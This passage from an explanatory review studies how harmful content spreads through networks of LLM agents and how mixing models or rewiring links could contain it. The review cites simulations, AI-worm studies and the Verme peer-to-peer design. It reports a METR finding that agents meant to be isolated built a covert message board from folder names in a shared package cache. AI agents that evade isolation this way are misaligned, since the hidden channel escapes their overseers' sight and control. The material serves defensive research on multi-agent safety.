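Liu also reports that the three companies' models have nearly the same preferences, with an average similarity of 0.972 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This scale is uninformative because agents with different preferences can also score close to 1. An agent that uses one approach a third of the time and divides the rest equally among the other approaches scores 0.95 against an agent with no preference.

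### Position in the network

An agent that always insists on one choice can change what everyone else does, so harmful influence does not have to involve false claims or malicious instructions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to use the same word. Running a language model for every meeting would have been too expensive, so the agents in each population chose words with probabilities previously extracted from a single model, either Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4.

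Once a population of 10,000 agents had settled on a word, the researchers replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the alternative. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. In a network with pronounced hubs, the median share was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they were the agents with the fewest links.

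Measured by link ends, the median threshold is about one sixth of the network's total wherever the committed agents are. The average agent in that network has 8.6 links, but the best-connected 2.5 per cent have about 55 each, which gives them 16 per cent of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of the agents have the same share on average, and the 35 per cent with the fewest links have roughly that share too. This makes sense because every link in the simulation was equally likely to produce the next meeting.

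The share of committed agents needed to overturn a population's preferred convention also depended on the model. In a fully connected population with committed agents in random positions, the median share was 17 per cent with GPT-4o and 44 per cent with QwQ-32B. These results do not show what happens when agents with different models interact.

Removing links makes a network safer against a worm that spreads along them, but it can make a convention easier to overturn. Contacts can only expose an agent to a worm, but they can also reinforce its existing beliefs and conventions. With Phi-4, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the preferred convention was 29 per cent in the fully connected population and 13 per cent in a network where each agent had four links. A likely reason is that a few committed agents can more easily outnumber an agent's other contacts when it has only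 four. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 24 per cent needed in the fully connected population and 31 per cent in the four-link network.

### What the experiments varied

None of these experiments places different models according to the links between agents and compares the result with random placement. The table shows how close each one comes to that comparison.

| Study | What could spread | Different models in one network? | Same content given to different models? | Positions varied? |
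|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* | malicious instructions | no | no, wording tuned for each model | no |
| Wu and colleagues | unsafe plans | no network, one handover | yes | no |
| Jamshidi | false claims | yes | yes, but results not separated by model | no |
| Liu | preferences in judging | yes, in one of two set-ups | no, each agent judged by its own preferences | no |
| Passaro and colleagues | choice of word | no | yes, in separate populations | yes, for committed agents only |

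A direct test would assign two models to the agents in one network alternately, in blocks and at random, using equal numbers of each model every time. For each arrangement, the researchers would introduce the same harmful messages and count how many agents adopt them. They would also need runs in which the agents cannot communicate, to subtract the failures that copies of one model produce independently.

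Measuring pairs of models beforehand would help explain the results but would not replace the network test, because agents summarise and reword what they read, whereas a worm copies itself exactly. A message that passes from one model through a second to a third arrives in the second model's words, possibly without the part that made it persuasive. A different model in the middle of a path may therefore weaken a message without blocking it, or reword it so that the next agent is more likely to accept it.

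## Assigning models, or links, among AI agents

To assign models to AI agents, a planner needs a map of which agents read each other's output and a table of probabilities. For each ordered pair of models, the table gives the chance that an agent running the second model takes up harmful content from an agent running the first. Order matters because harmful content may pass more often from one model to another than in the opposite direction. The planner could then look for the assignment with the smallest sum of these probabilities over all links, as with similar software products. The experiments in the previous section do not supply such a table, so the numbers in the next two subsections are hypothetical.

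### Two models and four contacts

Suppose half the agents in a large network run one model and half run another. Each agent reads the work of four others, and four different agents read its work. Harmful content passes with probability 0.4 between agents that run the same model and 0.1 between agents that run different ones.

If every agent runs the same model, an infected agent infects 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 others on average, so the outbreak grows. With random placement, about two of its four readers run the same model as it does, and the average falls to 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.0. If linked agents always run different models, the average is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the outbreak dies out after reaching fewer than two agents on average, including the first.

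The second row of the table repeats the calculation for content that passes between different models with probability 0.3.

| Probability between different models | One model | Random placement | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Every figure in the second row is above one, so alternation slows the spread but does not stop it. In a network with few short loops, an outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches about 77 per cent of agents if they all run one model, 63 per cent if models are placed at random and 40 per cent if they alternate. Fewer outbreaks also take hold with alternation. Counting those that die out, the average share of agents reached falls from 59 per cent with one model to 16 per cent with alternation.

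Planning matters most when the probability of spread between different models is between 0.1 and 0.25. In that range, outbreaks can grow under random placement but die out when models alternate.

These figures assume that all four readers are new contacts. If messages go both ways along each link, one of an infected agent's four contacts is the agent that infected it, so only three are new. If the infection passes between different models with a probability of 0.3, alternating the models then gives an average of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new infections per infected agent, just low enough to end the outbreak.

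Repeated messages make alternation less effective. If an agent sends the same content five times and each message has an independent probability of 0.1, the probability per link is 0.41. Alternation then gives 1.6, which is what a single model gives when each agent sends the content only once. The planner therefore needs the probability across all the messages sent along a link before someone removes the content, which may be far higher than the probability for one message.

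An average crossing rate can hide messages that work on every model, just as two software products can share a flaw. If one message in ten crosses every link and the others cross none, the average is 0.1, but alternating models does not stop the messages that cross. A planner who tests models should therefore record which messages crossed as well as how many.

### When models differ in resistance

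If content spreads more easily between agents on different models than between agents on the same model, neighbouring agents should use the same model. For example, if the probability of transmission is 0.1 within a model and 0.4 between models, each infected agent infects an average of 0.4 others when all agents use one model and 1.6 when neighbours alternate between models.

It is not clear which case is more common. In Liu's experiment on judging, the contagion coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between copies of one model and from 0.12 to 0.19 between different models. But Liu also cites values of 0.85 to 1.3 for GPT-4o's influence on DeepSeek, from an earlier paper by the same author. The coefficients are not probabilities, so they can't be entered directly in the planner's table. Coin flips also produced values of similar size.

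The probability of infection between two models can also depend on the direction. If models X and Y alternate, content passes from X to Y with probability *a* and from Y to X with probability *b*. With four readers per agent, the number of infections changes by a factor of 4*a* × 4*b* every two steps, or an average factor of 4√(*ab*) per step. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.02, the average factor is 0.4, the same as if both probabilities were 0.1. Resistant models at every second position can therefore contain an outbreak even if the models between them are easily misled. Using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, 0.26, would give a factor of 1.04 and wrongly suggest that the outbreak would grow.

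But if one model is that resistant, the planner should consider using it everywhere. Let *c* be the probability that content passes between two agents that both run X. Alternation contains outbreaks better than X alone only if *ab* is less than *c*², which means the two models must resist each other's errors better than the safer one resists its own. Suppose X takes up harmful content from any source with probability 0.2, and Y does so with probability 0.6. Using X alone gives 0.8 new infections per infected agent, so the outbreak dies out, while alternation gives about 1.4, so it grows.

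For an irregular network or more than two models, the planner can put the probability for each link into a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, as for the epidemic threshold. Small outbreaks die out if this eigenvalue is below one. A team of six agents with three available models has only 729 possible assignments, so a computer can compare them all.

### Choosing who knows whom

A planner who cannot change the agents' models may still be able to choose their links. Designers of peer-to-peer networks faced this problem with software, because nobody can tell the computers' owners which operating system to run. In these networks, ordinary computers exchange data directly, and each stores the internet addresses of a few others. A worm on one computer can read those addresses and attack the computers that use them.

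In *Verme* (2007), Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues proposed a network in which each computer stores the addresses of others on its own platform only within a small group. All its other contacts run a different platform, so a worm that exploits one platform cannot leave the group where it starts.

Verme modifies Chord, a design that arranges computers around a ring by giving each a 160-bit number. Each Chord computer stores the addresses of the next few computers on the ring and of others at distances that keep doubling, so a request for data can cross a very large ring in a few jumps. But the stored addresses include many computers with the same platform, so a worm could soon reach nearly every computer on that platform.

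Verme changes how computers get their numbers. The first part of each number is random and selects a stretch of the ring, the middle part identifies the platform, and the last part is a random position. With two platforms, such as Windows and Linux, the ring is divided into sections that alternate between them. A computer's nearest successors are in its own section or the next one, which runs the other platform. For each long-distance link, the computer skips ahead to the first computer on the other platform. If 10,000 computers formed 100 sections of equal size, a Windows worm could infect about 100 computers instead of nearly 5,000.

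Rearranging the links isn't enough, because a worm could request more addresses from the network. Chord answers such requests from any member. In Verme, a computer requesting an address must send a certificate of its position and platform, and the computer that answers checks whether the requester is entitled to that link. The reply is encrypted and returns along the same route, so the computers in between cannot read the address. Verme also stores half the copies of each piece of data on each platform and directs a requester to the copies on the platform it does not run.

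A false certificate can still defeat these checks. An attacker who joins with a Linux computer can collect the addresses of Windows computers and pass them to a worm. Freitas and colleagues do not claim to prevent this entirely. They propose sending the data itself back along the request's route, without revealing who supplied it, so that an impostor learns only the few addresses it needs for its own links. This slows the network.

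The 2007 paper describes a design but doesn't test it. *Verme* (Freitas, Marques and colleagues, 2009) reports simulations in which the network needed little more traffic than Chord and helped contain worms, or at least slow them.

The design gives up some connectivity in exchange. With two platforms, each Windows section reaches the rest of the ring only through Linux computers. If all the Linux computers fail, the Windows sections survive but lose contact with each other. Region colouring avoids this problem in router networks.

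Something similar could work for AI agents wherever a central program decides which of them work together. Freitas and colleagues point out that BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, already has such a program, the tracker, which gives each computer its neighbours. A program that hands out tasks to agents could likewise avoid passing work between agents that run the same model, except within small groups. It would also have to control any directory in which agents can look each other up, or an agent could find contacts outside its group.

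### Cutting links and adding new ones

Verme builds a network from scratch. Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, change the links in an existing network while each host keeps its software. In the six-host office with two variants, the best assignment left one link between hosts running the same software, A and C. If that link is cut, A and C can still communicate through B, and two variants protect the office as well as three did before.

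Their method begins by cutting every link between two hosts with the same software. It then adds links or cuts more of them according to a diversity score for each host:

diversity of a host = product of (1 − *v*) over the attack paths considered

*v* is the probability that an attacker can follow a given path to the host by breaking every machine along it. The method uses only paths of one or two steps, so each host can calculate its own score. If an attacker can break the host's own software with probability 0.4 and follow the most dangerous path through a proposed neighbour with probability 0.5, the new link multiplies the host's score by 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The method gives priority to links that lower the scores least when adding links, and to those whose removal raises the scores most when cutting them.

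Zhang and colleagues simulated the method on three real networks: a dense one of Facebook contacts, a medium-density one from e-mail at Enron, and a sparse one of internet operators. They compared it with leaving the network alone, replacing the cut links at random, and a simple form of colouring in which each host switches to the least common software. At the start, 10 to 30 per cent of hosts were infected. An infected host could always infect neighbours with the same software and sometimes those with different software, and it gained new exploits over time.

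In the dense network, cutting all the same-software links and then 60 per cent of the rest gave the best results. Fewer hosts were infected, and the largest connected group of healthy hosts was bigger than under any other method. But when the method added as many links as it cut, it did worse than leaving the network alone. The benefit in the dense network therefore seems to come mainly from having fewer links.

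In the e-mail network, the method beat colouring even when it replaced all the links it had cut, and it did better still with 40 per cent fewer links than remained after the first step. In the sparse network, where most hosts have at most three neighbours, all the methods led to similar numbers of infections. Cutting links without replacing them mainly broke the network apart.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing links works much better than colouring. Their tests support this for attackers who start in many places and learn new exploits. Against these attackers, colouring did about as badly as no defence in all three networks. But colouring is designed to stop a worm with one exploit and a single starting point. Their measure of each defence's drawbacks also favours cutting links, because it counts the links changed and the hosts that need new software but not the work lost when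 a link is removed. For AI agents, that work may include checking each other's answers.

### Links that carry corrections

An agent with more links receives more wrong answers, but it can also compare more answers before choosing one. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate the number of links that meets both an accuracy target and a limit on the spread of errors.

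To estimate accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours, and that the answers are independent and equally likely to be correct. If each answer has a 65 per cent chance of being correct, an agent with two neighbours is right about 72 per cent of the time, and an agent with four about 76 per cent. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90 per cent of the time.

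For errors, they calculate the average number of agents that one mistaken agent misleads:

*R* = *q* × *τ* × *k*

Here *k* is the number of links per agent, *τ* is how often an error passes along one link before its sender corrects it, and *q* is the share of exposures in which the recipient adopts the error. An error dies out if *R* is below one. In the example of 32 agents, *τ* is 0.12.

| Share of exposures that lead to adoption | Most links for errors to die out | Links that also give 90 per cent accuracy |
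|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 31 (all agents linked) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12 | none |

If agents adopt two thirds of the errors they see, the planner cannot both keep agents accurate and contain errors, however many links it removes. Having linked agents run different models might solve this by reducing the share of errors they adopt. If it lowered that share from two thirds to one third, 16 to 24 links per agent would satisfy both requirements. This is the main argument for assigning models instead of removing links.

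Mixing models could also make the votes more useful. Niu and colleagues assume that neighbours answer independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If 16 neighbours always give the same answer, their votes contain no more information than one vote. But a model that rejects another model's errors may also ignore its corrections, in which case the links between them give no protection. A planner would have to measure how readily true claims and false claims each spread from one model to another.

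The number of links does not always affect the spread. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages and divides them among its contacts, each link carries fewer messages as links are added. *R* then stays the same however many links there are, so cutting links does not change whether a new error starts to multiply, although lower adoption still helps prevent it.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, but it tests little beyond the arithmetic. They planted a false answer in one agent and gave the agents two, four or five links each. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours adopted the answer, exactly one third of those exposed in each case. The prompts gave a reliability figure for each source, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the source with the higher figure. The false reports were rated 0.80 and two of the six private sources were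 rated lower, so a third of the recipients adopted the answer. Niu and colleagues call this a test of following instructions, and they did not measure whether more links made the agents more accurate.

Liu provides some evidence that additional checks reduce harmful influence. When three judges voted on an agent's work instead of one judge deciding alone, the contagion coefficient fell by an average of 69 per cent over four runs. All three judges ran the same model and had nearly the same preferences, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity. Chance may have contributed, but the result suggests that an agent with only one model available should still seek several opinions before acting on any of them.

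### Obstacles to assigning models

Few companies develop leading models, and a company's models may be closely related. Models from different companies can also fail on the same input. For example, most of the unsafe work histories made both Qwen and DeepSeek fail. A planner should therefore treat two models as different variants only after testing them on the same harmful content. But two models are enough for a proper colouring of a chain of agents, or of a coordinator and its workers if the workers do not communicate with each other.

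Different instructions might turn one model into several variants, much as a compiler can make many versions of one program. In Liu's experiment, three copies of DeepSeek-chat with the same neutral instructions for judging influenced each other more than three copies with different instructions. After removing each agent's influence on itself, the eigenvalue was 0.498 with the same instructions and 0.299 with different ones. But the second set-up averaged 0.391 over four runs, so the benefit may be only half as large as the first comparison suggests. Different instructions don't change the model itself, so they may do little against content that exploits a weakness in its training.

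A planner may not know which model an agent runs, because a company can sell an agent without naming its model. Two competing products may use the same one. The model behind a service's name can also change. Liu, for example, used a service called DeepSeek-chat and identified the model behind it as deepseek-v4-flash. If a provider replaces the model, an assignment of different models can suddenly become a monoculture. A buyer can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, or download a model with public weights and run it. For agents owned by others, something like Verme's certificates could state which model is in use, but somebody trustworthy would have to issue and check them.

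Links can also appear while the agents are running. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used in July. METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated. They had access to a shared store of software packages, and some noticed traces of other agents' downloads there. One agent then began leaving messages in the store's cache by creating folders with the text in their names, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

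A planner who looked only at the intended links would have seen no network. When all agents can read one message board, any agent can contact any other, so the placement of models helps as little as it does against a scanning worm. If each agent reads messages from 50 others, all running different models from its own, and harmful content passes with a probability of 0.03, each infected agent still infects 1.5 others on average. The remedy is to close such channels, or at least to give each group of agents its own store, and to use model assignment to protect the links that remain.

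Agents on the open internet have many owners and no common planner. Each owner could still choose a model by colour flipping, or the agents might negotiate the choice themselves. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests this kind of cooperation by having language models exchange messages with their neighbours until each picks a group that none of its neighbours is in. *LoopBench* (2025) gives language models a similar task in which each sees only its immediate neighbours. A simple colouring program scored better than every language model tested. An owner would therefore do better to leave the choice to such a program, which is also harder to mislead with persuasive text.

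Getting owners to follow an assignment is harder than calculating it. An owner who switches to a less common model pays for the change, while much of the benefit goes to neighbouring agents. False reports about which model an agent uses are also a problem, as they are for hosts that choose their own software. A company that runs a marketplace for agents could reduce both problems by checking which model each agent uses and charging less for rare models.

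Models also differ in price and ability. A firm that alternates its best model with a weaker one may lose more through ordinary mistakes than it saves by preventing outbreaks. But the firm need not change half its agents. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with 100 workers, all running the same model, and each agent adopts a harmful error from another with probability 0.4. If one worker makes such an error, the coordinator adopts it with probability 0.4 and then passes it to 40 per cent of the other 99 workers, so about 16 of them adopt it on average. If the coordinator runs a different model and the probability between models is 0.1, the average falls to about one, because the error has to cross between models twice and the lower probability applies each time. With a probability of 0.3, the average is still about nine. Changing the model of one agent in 101 could therefore be worth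 a high price, provided the new coordinator is good enough at its job.

### Where a planner could start

A fixed workflow within one firm avoids most of these obstacles. Suppose a software company uses one agent to write code, a second to review it, a third to test it and a fourth to release it. The company chooses all four models, can keep their versions fixed, and knows which agent reads whose work. Two models are enough to make each agent differ from the one before it. If the company can change only one agent's model, the reviewer's is a natural choice, because an error the reviewer catches never reaches the later steps. The map of links also needs to include shared files and memories, because their content can reach other agents without passing through the reviewer.

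The company can measure its own table of probabilities by planting errors in one model's work, giving that work to another model, and counting how often the second model repeats them. About 60 trials for each ordered pair are usually enough to distinguish a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Three models make nine ordered pairs, including each model with itself, so the company needs about 540 trials. It should repeat them after every version change and include correct but unfamiliar claims, to check that the models do not reject those as well.

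The table can narrow the choice to a few assignments, which the company can then test in the whole workflow with the same planted errors. The comparison should include using the safest single model at every step, not just the one the company already uses. If that model lets through as few errors as the best mixture, the company has no reason to pay for a second model.
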